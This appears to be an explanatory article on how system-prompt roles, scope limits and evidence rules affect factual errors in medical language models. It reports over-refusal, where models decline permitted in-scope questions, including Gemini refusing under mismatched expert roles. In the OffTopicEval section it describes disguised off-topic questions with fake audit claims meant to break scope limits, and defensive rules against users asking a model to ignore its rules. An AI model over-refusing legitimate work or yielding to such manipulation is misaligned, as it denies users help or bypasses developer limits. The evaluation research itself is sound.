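# Domain-constrained prompting against factual error in medical language models

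## What a domain constraint is and which errors it targets

Domain-constrained prompting adapts a general-purpose language model to a specialist field through written instructions alone. The developer of a medical chatbot or a drafting tool for a hospital ward might instruct the model to act as a clinician, answer only certain kinds of questions, rely on specified documents, and say so when there is no answer. Together, these standing instructions form a domain constraint. Developers write them largely to reduce factual errors, meaning statements that contradict the medical evidence or the patient's own record. The instructions cost almost nothing and take effect at once, which explains much of their popularity. How well they work depends on the instruction and the kind of error.

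### How a prompt changes an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and during training they adjust billions of numbers, the model's weights, until its predictions of what comes next are good. To answer a question, the program takes the text in front of it (the prompt), splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could follow. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Each step computes

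$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{prompt, answer so far};\ \text{weights})$$

That loop has no step for looking up facts. In *A roadmap for medical large language models*, Sha, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this kind of training favours statistically coherent text over correct text, so a model with incomplete clinical information can produce plausible but unsupported text.

The developer usually writes part of the prompt, called the system prompt, which the user never sees. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, describe it as the standing layer of instruction that a deployed model receives before any user's message. They collected 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, from 62 vendors and sorted the text with a simple classifier. About 58% of the words concerned tools and protocols, and about 3% concerned the assistant's identity or persona.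 Of 4,725 emphatic rule lines (those containing NEVER or MUST NOT), 229 concerned hallucination or accuracy. Most of the prompts come from chat assistants and coding agents, so the collection is a guide to system prompts in general but a poor guide to those in clinical products.

System-level instructions persist across conversations, and *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes them as constraints with higher priority than the user's request. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) gives the usual ranking as the system message first, then the user's message, then web results or other tool outputs. A model should follow this ranking when instructions conflict, but there is no guarantee that it will.

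The probabilities in the formula above depend partly on the system prompt, so a developer who changes the prompt can change every probability without changing the weights. Suppose a nurse asks for the dose of a drug that regulators approved after the model's training ended. Without an instruction covering this case, the model will probably produce a dose, because answers to dosing questions nearly always contain one. Adding "say so if you do not know" to the prompt makes "I do not know" a more likely continuation. No wording will make the correct dose likely, except by luck, because it was never in the training text. Wording can help more with an older drug, whose dose may be in that text. "You are a pharmacist" makes the model more likely to produce continuations that resemble what pharmacists write, and some of those may be more accurate than its default answer.

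*Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the technique, concludes that prompt wording mainly activates knowledge a model already has. *Beyond Elicitation* (2025), another review, makes the same criticism of software that automatically searches for better wordings.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) also provides direct evidence that a one-line role changes the computation inside a fixed model. The study ran 17 open models on 100 general queries, with 20 system prompts and with none. At each layer, it compared the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing a token, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. It counted a layer as altered when the score fell below 0.95. Comparisons under identical prompts averaged 0.997. In the 14 smaller models, expert-role prompts, such as "You are a medical doctor specializing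 in cardiology," altered 26% of layers on average, against 5% for near-empty prompts such as "You are an AI."

The standard deviation between models was nearly as large as the average. Usama and Chang did not measure whether the answers became more accurate. A prompt that asked for a Shakespearean actor altered 61% of layers, more than twice the figure for the expert roles, which suggests that depth of change should not be read as medical benefit.

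### Prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights. Sha and colleagues list the main methods, which include continued training on biomedical literature and guidelines, as with MEDITRON, and training on sample consultations, as with ChatDoctor. Methods that need less computation adjust only a small fraction of the weights. What the model learns stays available under every later prompt, but it goes out of date until someone trains the model again.

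A prompt's effect ends with the conversation. *Prompt Baking* (2024) addresses this limitation by training a model to reproduce, without the prompt, the probabilities it gives with the prompt, which in effect moves the instruction into the weights.

In retrieval, software searches a store of guidelines, leaflets or patient records and places the relevant passages in the prompt before the model answers. The model's weights stay fixed, but the prompt now contains facts that may not have been in its training data. So a prompt can add knowledge when it includes retrieved documents, although instructions alone cannot. Sha and colleagues expect retrieval to improve factual consistency only where somebody controls and validates the sources, and Pham and Vo (2024) warn in *Towards Reliable Medical Question Answering* that models can favour the knowledge in their weights over the text in the prompt.

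A prompt can name a guideline without supplying its text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, advise clinicians to include patient details and a named guideline in their questions. One of their examples asks for alternatives to metformin, a diabetes drug, according to the 2023 guidelines of two specialist bodies. Unless the system retrieves those guidelines, the model answers from what it learned about them in training, and the answer may name them either way. Liu and colleagues also tell clinicians to check the output against primary literature and medical databases.

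### A prompt in four parts

Here is a short system prompt, made up for illustration, for an assistant that gives information about medicines.

1. Role instruction: "You are a clinical pharmacist who answers questions about medicines."
2. Scope limit: "Answer only questions about doses, interactions and side effects of medicines for adults. Turn away all other questions."
3. Evidence restriction: "Use only the product leaflets and the patient record supplied with the question, and name the passage behind each claim."
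4. Instruction to decline: "If these documents do not contain the answer, say that you do not know and refer the user to a pharmacist."

The role instruction, which many papers call a persona, specifies who the model should act as. The evidence restriction requires source documents, so in practice it depends on retrieval or on a person who pastes them in. Without these documents, requiring a citation is worse than useless, because the model can only generate citations from its weights.

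The scope limit tells the assistant to refuse questions on certain topics, while the instruction to decline applies when the documents don't contain the answer. A question about a child's dose of ibuprofen is outside the scope, so the assistant should refuse it even if the leaflet has the answer. A question about an adult's dose is within the scope, so the assistant should abstain (decline or say that it does not know) only if the documents don't contain the answer. Declining a question that it should have answered, such as one about an adult dose that the leaflet gives, is called over-refusal.

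### Four kinds of error

Much of the literature calls all of these errors hallucinations. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, apply the word to any misleading medical content that a model generates. Pham and Vo use an older distinction between output that contradicts the input and output that the input can neither confirm nor refute. When judging a prompt, it helps to sort errors by where a checker would have to look to find them.

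A wrong fact is a claim about something real that contradicts established medical knowledge. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model recommended tetracycline for a woman with suspected Lyme disease who was 28 weeks pregnant, although amoxicillin is the safe and effective choice in pregnancy. A reader could catch this mistake by checking any competent reference work.

An invented entity is harder to refute because there is no entry to look up. Kim and colleagues give the example of "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist. They also reproduce a real audio transcript in which software wrote that a patient was taking "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". *HAD* (2025) sets out a general classification of such errors that separates facts the model recalled incorrectly from entities it made up. Making up entities is usually called fabrication, a term that also covers invented protocols, findings and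 references.

Another type of error is a claim that the supplied record does not support, even though it may be medically plausible. *CuraView* (2026), which describes a system that checks clinical documents against patients' records, gives the example of an appendectomy that the patient never had. Appendectomies are common, so the error is detectable only because the operation is missing from the record. An invented operation is also a fabrication, so the categories overlap. Whether the record supports a claim can be a subtle judgement. Kim and colleagues mark "leg swelling" as an error in a summary of a note in which the patient denied edema, because edema can occur anywhere in the body, though many clinicians would accept the wording.

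An omission leaves out something the reader needed. For example, an answer about the acne drug isotretinoin might give the correct dose and common side effects but fail to mention that pregnant women must not take it. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, judges that a missing contraindication may do as much harm as a fabrication. Almost any answer leaves something out, so the category needs a threshold. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* gives a sensible one for discharge instructions: the missing information must appear in the reference text and be necessary for safe and effective care.

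Only some researchers count omissions as errors. None of the twelve error types in Kim and colleagues' detailed table is an omission, while the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) lists "critical clinical omission" beside knowledge errors, fabricated evidence and unsupported assertions. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* scored summaries of 100 emergency visits for inaccuracy, hallucination and omission. It found that models could write accurate summaries but were prone to hallucinating and leaving out relevant information, though the average error had a low potential for harm. A study that didn't count omissions would have recorded fewer errors in the same summaries.

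### Which part is aimed at which error

Developers use the role instruction mainly to reduce wrong facts, hoping that a clinical role will make the model draw on the more clinical knowledge in its weights. The scope limit also targets wrong facts, by keeping the assistant away from subjects where its answers are weak or untested. The evidence restriction targets unsupported claims, and requiring a named passage should also make invented drugs and references easier to catch. The instruction to decline covers questions that the documents don't answer, where the model would otherwise fill the gap, often with a fabrication.

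The example prompt does not target omissions. The scope limit, the evidence restriction and the instruction to decline all lead the assistant to say less, and an assistant that follows them perfectly can still leave out the warning about pregnancy. A developer who worries about omissions has to ask for completeness separately, for instance with a line that requires the assistant to list every contraindication in the leaflet.

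A domain constraint that targets the right error may not eliminate it. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool for nurses' shift notes in several Taiwanese hospitals. During testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had documented. The developers rewrote the prompt to confine the model to the supplied input and forbid new values, in effect an evidence restriction, and required a nurse to confirm each note. They still judged the remaining risk unacceptable for vital signs, so they stopped using the model for them and displayed the recorded values directly.

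The question itself can also cause errors. If a user asks for the dose of Penmerol, a drug that doesn't exist, the question contains a false premise, which is a detail that is untrue or refers to something nonexistent. The example prompt doesn't tell the assistant to check the question, so the assistant has to notice on its own that no leaflet matches and then decline.

### Counting right, wrong and declined

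A constraint that works partly by making the model decline some questions changes how many get an answer, so a single accuracy figure will be misleading. Evaluators therefore have to score each response as right, wrong or declined. An answer is wrong if it contains any of the four errors, with omissions subject to the threshold above.

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume 100 questions that all have a correct answer.

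| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors, share of all questions | Errors, share of answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Constrained model | 70 | 8 | 22 | 8% | 10.3% (8 of 78) |
| Unconstrained model that declines 22 questions at random | 62.4 | 15.6 | 22 | 15.6% | 20% |

The constrained model makes 12 fewer errors and gives 10 fewer correct answers. If no answer flipped between right and wrong, the 22 refusals replaced 12 errors and 10 correct answers, and those 10 are over-refusals. A developer could truthfully report that errors fell by 60%, from 20 to 8, without mentioning the lost correct answers.

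The random row, whose figures are averages, shows why both error rates are necessary. Declining questions at random lowers errors as a share of all questions, and declining every question would bring them to zero. But random declining leaves the error rate among answered questions at 20%. The constrained model's rate falls to 10.3%, so it answers some questions better or is more likely to decline questions it would have got wrong. Such selective declining depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

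Whether the constraint is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*k*, the unconstrained model scores 80 − 20*k* and the constrained one 70 − 8*k*, so the constrained model does better once *k* exceeds 10/12, or about 0.83. In medicine, a wrong dose will usually do more harm than a right one does good, which puts *k* above 1 and favors the constraint. The weak point in this calculation is scoring every refusal as 0, because a refusal can also do harm. A pharmacist who gets one can check a reference book, but a patient at home at night may have nothing else to consult.

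## Assigning the model a medical role

A role instruction is usually one sentence, such as "You are a clinical pharmacist", and often opens the system prompt. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the Wharton business school, quotes guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that recommend assigning roles, such as a tax analyst or a Python developer.

Developers who assign a model a medical role hope it will reproduce an expert's accuracy as well as style, since pharmacists are right about medicines more often than people on an internet forum.

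A model can imitate a pharmacist's style (milligrams, drug classes, a firm tone) without giving the right dose. Developers also train chat models to answer accurately whatever the role, which leaves less room for a role to improve accuracy. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton report, told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that people once assumed personas would help a lot but "it matters less today".

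### One sentence in an emergency department

Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on clinical decisions in *The Persona Paradox*. They added the sentence "You are a [role]" to the system prompt and held everything else fixed, including the task instructions and the patient's details. The medical roles were an emergency department physician and an emergency department nurse. The controls were a "helpful assistant" and an unmodified system prompt.

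The five models tested all had medical training: four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and Google's MedGemma-27B. Most developers start from general-purpose models, which may respond differently; Kim and colleagues found that medical and general-purpose models hallucinate at different rates.

In the triage task, each model read a case and replied with one letter, which stood for staying at home, seeking routine care or seeking emergency care. The researchers took 1,466 cases of suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain) from an urban academic hospital, and added 201 routine-care cases. They also tested the models for unsafe advice with a separate set of 466 open-ended patient questions.

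The two emergency roles raised accuracy in the emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points over no role, but often lowered it in the routine cases. This loss was comparable to the gain according to the abstract, but about 10 points according to the results section.

Even the smaller loss matters, because its weight depends on who uses the tool. If a role gains 20 points on emergencies and loses 10 on everything else, it breaks even when one case in three is an emergency. A family doctor's telephone line, where far fewer callers are in danger, would lose accuracy overall. (These are roughly the largest effects in the study, so the one-in-three figure is only an illustration.)

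Calibration moved in the same direction as accuracy. Abdullahi and colleagues measured it with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The usual method sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

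Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. If a model puts 90% confidence on each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, its ECE is 20 points. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. In this study, confidence means the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose, not any certainty it expressed in words.

The emergency roles lowered ECE by about 20 points in the emergency cases and raised it in the routine ones. This finding is not fully separate from the accuracy results, because ECE depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model's confidence stays at 90% while its accuracy rises from 65% to 85%, its ECE drops from 25 points to 5, even though its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

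### Better knowledge or a lower threshold

A triage model can gain accuracy by getting better at telling a stroke from a migraine, or by sending more people to hospital if most patients in the test belong there.

Abdullahi and colleagues measured each model's risk propensity, the share of all cases it labels as emergencies, whatever the correct label. Medical roles raised this share by up to 0.21, with the largest rise in HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. Across all 1,667 triage cases, a rise of that size means about 350 more patients sent to emergency care. If all of them came from the stroke group and belonged in emergency care, accuracy in that group would rise by about 24 points with no gain in knowledge. Labeling more cases as emergencies could therefore be enough to produce the gain in accuracy, but this doesn't prove that it did, because the largest shift in propensity and the largest gain in accuracy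 may belong to different models.

The loss in routine cases also suggests that the medical role lowers the model's threshold for calling something an emergency, rather than improving its medical knowledge. Better knowledge should help, or at least not hurt, in both groups. A lower threshold helps when patients are seriously ill and hurts when they aren't, which matches the results.

The types of error also fit this reading, though less clearly. Over-triage means giving a low-risk patient an urgent label, and under-triage means giving a high-risk patient a label that is not urgent enough. Abdullahi and colleagues divide the number of over-triage errors by the number of under-triage errors and call the result risk sensitivity. Medical roles raised it by up to 0.76, on HuatuoGPT-o1-70B. But the ratio can rise because a model raises more false alarms or because it misses fewer emergencies, which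 are very different outcomes for a hospital.

Separate rates for missed emergencies and false alarms would be more informative. A still better test would be whether the model's probabilities rank emergency patients above routine ones more reliably with the role than without it. If they don't, the role has only moved the threshold for classifying a case as an emergency.

The study's design limits any answer in two ways. The groups differ in more than urgency, since one consists of suspected strokes at a single hospital and the other of various routine complaints. Abdullahi and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested no primary-care role. A "family doctor" instruction might work better for the routine cases, or it might lead the model to advise stroke patients to stay at home.

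The emergency physician role can still be a reasonable choice for a stroke unit, because a missed stroke usually does far more harm than an unnecessary assessment. Under that role, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B had a risk sensitivity of 0.01, or about one over-triage error for every hundred under-triage errors, so it still sent too few people to hospital. Developers should treat the instruction as a choice of threshold and not count the extra accuracy as extra medical knowledge.

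Abdullahi and colleagues tried "bold" and "cautious" versions of the emergency physician role, and neither consistently led to more escalation than the other. On HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, the cautious physician labelled 72% of cases as emergencies and the bold one 69%. On MedGemma-27B, the cautious physician labelled 85% as emergencies and the bold one 87%. In several models, both adjectives raised escalation slightly above the plain role. "Cautious" is ambiguous here because a cautious doctor might send everyone to hospital or might hesitate to declare an emergency.

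### What clinicians made of the answers

The 466 patient questions had no answer key, so Abdullahi and colleagues used three language models to rank the responses. The medical roles generally ranked above the controls for safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy. But on HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, the nurse role ranked below the helpful assistant for factual accuracy in questions about misdiagnosis and health misinformation.

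Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, then compared 50 pairs of safety answers without knowing which role had produced which. When they reported at least 50% confidence in their choice, they preferred the medical role 77.5% of the time. Their agreement was moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This kappa was calculated from only 16 responses. For the reasoning behind triage decisions, they reported low confidence in 95.9% of their responses, which left too few to calculate a kappa.

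The researchers had also picked only pairs on which the automated judges were unanimous, so the preference may not hold for ordinary answers. Whether such judges can stand in for clinicians is a separate testing problem. Preferring an answer is also different from checking it for errors.

### Expert roles on exam questions

If a medical role makes a model more likely to produce correct medical or scientific statements, it should raise the model's score on exam questions. Exam questions test this more cleanly because there is no threshold to lower.

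Basil and colleagues tested six general models from OpenAI and Google on 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry from GPQA Diamond, and on 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. They asked each question 25 times under each prompt. On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably beat the baseline on any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role, and there were nine significant losses.

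The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained 8.9 points on MMLU-Pro when told it was an engineering expert. The only significant gain on GPQA Diamond was 9.8 points, when Gemini 2.5 Flash was told it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up. A gain from such an unlikely prompt is a good reason to distrust isolated gains.

Ignorant roles had a clearer effect. The "toddler" role lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton. So a role can keep a model from using what it knows but seldom adds to it, which makes sense if the default answer already uses most of the relevant knowledge. However, the baseline's system prompt described "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment compared expert roles with generic praise more than with a neutral prompt.

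A mismatched role can also cause over-refusal. When given an expert role from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts per question, usually on the ground that it lacked the expertise. A hospital assistant assigned the role of cardiologist might refuse a reasonable question about a rash for the same reason.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, a preprint from the University of Southern California, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report that assigning a role lowered accuracy. On MMLU, an older exam with 14,042 questions, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a role of about five tokens, and 66.3% with one of about 150. They suggest that a role pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Their remedy, PRISM, trains a model to reproduce the role's behaviour only on requests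 where the role improved the answer.

Hu and colleagues scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, not by having them write out answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% that guessing would give, when the "expert" prompt described a helpful assistant. The added text probably disturbed the probabilities of the letters rather than the model's knowledge of social science. MMLU files its health questions under "Other", where the researchers used the same helpful assistant description, so the study didn't test a medical role on medical questions. The models were also small, mostly with 7 or 8 billion weights.

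*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which took each answer from the model's full response, found less damage. It tested nine models on 27 tasks, including 818 health questions. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks when its role named a fairly specific field. With very narrow roles, however, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

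Luz de Araujo and colleagues also added details that should not matter, such as a name or a favourite colour. In the worst of many cases, scores fell by almost 30 points, which is reason enough to leave an invented name and life story out of a clinical prompt unless someone has tested them.

The evidence from medical exams is thinner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5...*, asked five models 300 eye-care questions, three times under each of two prompts. GPT-4 showed the largest difference, scoring 70.9% with a neutral prompt and 68.9% as an "ophthalmology expert", but no difference was statistically significant. The expert prompt also told the model that it had to answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role. A developer who copied that instruction would discourage the model from abstaining.

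In a dental study, by contrast, models were more accurate when assigned a role. *Accuracy of large language models for infective endocarditis prophylaxis in dental procedures* describes a test of seven models on 28 true/false questions about antibiotics that protect high-risk dental patients from a heart infection. Each model answered with and without the role of an experienced dentist. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 90.0% with the role, according to a systematic review, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*. That is fewer than two extra correct answers per run. The gain may be real, perhaps because "dentist" steers the model towards the dental guideline, but it needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

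### How far multiple choice reaches

Multiple-choice tests suit the narrow question of whether a role improves recall, because their fixed answers and many items can reveal a difference of a few points that a clinician reading transcripts would miss. Their results give little support to the idea that calling a capable model an expert makes it more knowledgeable.

These multiple-choice tests leave out much of what clinical use involves. The correct answer is among the options, so the model doesn't have to produce a dose or drug name itself. A one-letter answer can't show whether the model would omit a contraindication, and the model rarely gets credit for declining to answer. Of the four kinds of error in a medical answer, these tests mostly detect wrong facts.

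The triage experiment shares this weakness, since its models also answered with a letter. Its accuracy gain therefore does not show whether an emergency physician role reduces invented drugs or false references. The rankings of patient answers are more relevant because factual accuracy was one of the criteria, but a ranking shows only which answer looked better, and that answer could be the less bad of two fabrications. This evidence gives developers no good reason to expect a role to reduce fabrications.

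A role that does not change a model's exam score could still cause harm in a clinic. It might leave recall unchanged but alter which patients go to hospital, which an exam in ophthalmology or chemistry would not measure.

### Tone, format and caution

The better argument for roles concerns how an answer reads. Hu and colleagues found that long expert roles raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and by 0.60 for science and engineering answers, on a ten-point scale scored by another model. They attribute the science gain to a more structured format, not new facts. In a hospital, better extraction could help pull a medication list from a referral letter. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* suggests that physicians may work better with a model that behaves like a trusted colleague than with one that behaves like a search engine.

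An expert manner can also hide mistakes. When Hu and colleagues had Mistral-7B score its own answers, it rated those written as a mathematician higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. But a separate judge found that the same role lowered its maths score from 9.05 to 6.10. Hu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the longer, step-by-step answers, which looked better than they were. In *The Clinical Fingerprint*, Ayadi (2026) warns of a similar problem in medicine, where models often mimic a doctor's confidence while giving contradictory advice.

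Changing the tone can also change the advice. *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* (Incze, Khademioore and colleagues, 2026) reviewed three studies of roles. In one, prompts framed for a health professional generally brought answers closer to clinical guidelines, but patient-style prompts did better for nutrition. Another compared roles such as psychiatrist, psychoanalyst and wellness coach. No role was consistently best, and extreme roles sometimes led to unsafe advice, including recommendations of high-risk activities. Both studies were very small, with 24 and 20 responses.

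Hu and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that a role can make a model more cautious. A "safety monitor" role raised one model's refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to trick a model into harmful output, from 53.2% to 70.9%. Two other models, which had lost their safety training when their developers retrained them on reasoning examples, refused almost nothing with or without a role. A role can strengthen behavior a model learned in training, but it is a poor way to create that behavior. However, these results concern refusing malicious requests, which is a different skill from admitting ignorance about a drug.

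When a developer wants a particular clinical behaviour, it is usually better to ask for it directly. The prompt "You are a cautious emergency physician" leaves the model to determine when to advise emergency care. "Advise emergency care for sudden weakness on one side, a drooping face or slurred speech" specifies some of the criteria, which a clinician can check, dispute and test on relevant cases. Basil and colleagues likewise advise organisations to work on task-specific instructions before adding expert roles. The role can then be used just to set the register, for example by specifying that the answers are for ward pharmacists.

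Even that effect may wear off. *Persistent Personas* (Luz de Araujo et al., 2026) found that as a conversation went on, models kept to their roles less well and their answers drifted towards those of a model with no role. A team that depends on a particular tone or level of caution should check replies late in a conversation as well as early ones.

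## Limiting which questions the model may answer

A scope limit leaves a model's knowledge and manner as they were and changes only the set of questions it answers.

### From question to reply

In principle, the model first judges whether a question is in scope, then answers, redirects the user or declines. The medicines assistant in the example prompt may discuss doses, interactions and side effects for adults, so it answers a question about the highest daily dose of paracetamol for an adult. "Which antidepressant should I choose?" is out of scope, so it declines, ideally pointing the user to a doctor. A user who writes that she has just swallowed thirty tablets has in a sense asked about a dose, but the assistant should reply with an emergency number.

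When the limit is only a line in the system prompt, the model produces the judgement about whether the question is allowed together with the reply, token by token. Some developers add a separate model call that only classifies the question, so they can see each judgement and count the mistakes.

An evaluation of a scope limit should count both answers to out-of-scope questions and refusals of in-scope ones (over-refusal). Boundary cases can lead to either mistake. "Can I take ibuprofen while breastfeeding?" comes from an adult but concerns a baby, and the example prompt doesn't specify whether such questions are in scope. A scope limit doesn't prevent errors on in-scope questions that rest on a false detail or ask for information the model lacks.

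### How the mix of questions changes the error rate

Suppose users send 1,000 questions, 800 in scope and 200 out of scope. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The model gets 5% of the in-scope questions wrong and 25% of the out-of-scope ones. The imperfect limit in the table lets through 30% of the out-of-scope questions and declines 10% of the in-scope ones.

| | In-scope questions answered | Outside questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
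|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 800 | 200 | 90 | 9% |
| Perfect limit | 800 | 0 | 40 | 5% |
| Imperfect limit | 720 | 60 | 51 | 6.5% |

If $q$ is the share of answered questions that lie outside the scope, the error rate is

$$e = e_{\text{in}} + q\,(e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}})$$

The limit changes only $q$, which falls from 20% to zero in the perfect case and to 7.7% in the imperfect one. The in-scope error rate, $e_{\text{in}}$, is 5% in every row. So the limit removes risky questions, but a user who gets an answer to an in-scope question runs the same risk of error as before.

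Over-refusal doesn't lower the error rate either, at least when it falls on in-scope questions at random. If the model with the imperfect limit had answered all 800 in-scope questions, its error rate would have been slightly lower, at 6.4% (55 of 860). By declining 80 of them, it lost 76 correct answers, and out-of-scope questions became a larger share of those it answered.

The benefit also depends on which questions users ask. If only 20 of the 1,000 questions were out of scope, the error rate without a limit would be 5.4%, and a perfect limit would lower it only to 5%. If 200 were out of scope but easy, with a 2% error rate, a perfect limit would raise the overall error rate from 4.4% to 5%. A limit therefore lowers the error rate only if it excludes subjects where the model is weaker, and a boundary based on a department's responsibilities may not do that.

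### Twenty-one assistants and the wrong questions

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured both mistakes on 21 invented assistants in *OffTopicEval*. Each assistant is a long system prompt with a role, lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, rules against manipulation, a fixed sentence for refusals and some sample replies. Four are for health care. CareCompanion helps patients prepare for appointments and keep track of their medicines, MediScheduler books appointments, MindEase offers breathing exercises and wellbeing check-ins, and PolicyBuddy explains health insurance.

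None of the four assistants answers clinical questions, so the test is closer to booking hospital appointments than to advising on medication. Their prompts do show how to redirect users well. In one sample reply, MediScheduler responds to a question about antibiotics by offering to book an appointment. In another, CareCompanion directs a user with chest pain to the emergency services.

The researchers had ChatGPT-5 write 50 in-scope questions per assistant, and three annotators checked them. The plain out-of-scope questions were 3,351 short items from MMLU, the exam used in some of the persona studies, on subjects from accounting to virology. A small model first screened out items that seemed relevant to an assistant's domain, but it compared each item with only one randomly chosen assistant, and all 21 assistants then received the same set. A nutrition question could therefore have reached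 CareCompanion, whose prompt allows general lifestyle guidance.

Llama-3.3 70B then rewrote every outside question for each assistant to look like a task from that assistant's own field, for instance by turning the exam's answer options into entries in a booking form. It was also told to add claims that a refusal would break an audit or a compliance test. Patients don't write like that, so results on the disguised questions are best read as a stress test.

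These are the English results for ten of the models, in percent:

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain outside questions refused | Disguised outside questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
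| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

Llama-3.3 70B answered 30% of the plain questions from outside its domain, the same rate as in the invented example. Mistral and Gemma instead refused more than a quarter of the questions they should have answered. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused disguised questions far more often than plain ones, which is hard to explain.

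Turning on reasoning before the answer, an option in some models, made the limit less predictable. It cut Qwen-3 32B's refusals of plain outside questions from 97% to 38% but raised Qwen-3 30B's from 82% to nearly 100%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Developers still have to test the model they will run, because two models from the same company can behave quite differently under the same prompt.

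Lei and colleagues report small tests for MediScheduler alone, on three models with 4 to 15 billion parameters. The models refused 78% to 94% of the out-of-scope questions that were asked plainly, but 0% to 57% of those that were disguised.

Disguising the exam questions as banking tasks also made the models less accurate. Llama-3.3's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 71.3%, and four other models lost similar amounts. The invented example assumed that the outside questions that get past the limit are no harder than the rest. If they are harder, with an error rate of 40% instead of 25%, the imperfect limit leaves 7.7% of answers wrong instead of 6.5%.

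### How much the wording matters

Most of the effect came from the longer instructions. Lei and colleagues split the system prompts into eight parts and added them back one at a time. With only the opening description of the assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 18% of plain questions outside its scope. Adding the lists of tasks and forbidden behaviour raised this to 33%, and adding the fifth part raised it to 73%. In the published prompts, that part tells the assistant to stay in scope when a user asks it to ignore its rules, and to discard an off-topic request bundled with a legitimate one.

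Qwen-3 30B and Phi-4 also improved sharply at that step. The single sentence in the example prompt, "Turn away all other questions", is therefore probably not detailed enough, and a developer could start by adding a rule for mixed messages. But adding more text doesn't always help. Llama-3.3 peaked at 85% with six parts and fell to 71% with all eight. Under the full prompt, Mistral refused far more disguised questions but accepted only 72% of in-scope questions, down from 91%.

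The researchers also tried adding a reminder after the user's question. One version tells the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt (which the reminder doesn't repeat) and decide whether to respond. The other tells the model to first reduce the question to its simplest form, which should expose a disguised question.

To compare the results, Lei and colleagues combined both mistakes in one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for in-scope questions, $A$, and the average refusal rate for plain and disguised outside questions, $R$:

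$$S = \frac{2AR}{A + R}$$

The score is low if either rate is low. Llama-3.3 accepts 99.6% and refuses an average of 37.0%, so it scores 53.9. The next table shows the effect of the reminder about the system prompt.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted (%) | Disguised questions refused (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 → 98.3 | 4.2 → 85.4 | 53.9 → 95.0 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6 → 86.2 | 24.0 → 96.8 | 65.1 → 91.9 |
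| GPT-5 | 99.1 → 98.2 | 63.4 → 73.4 | 89.0 → 91.9 |
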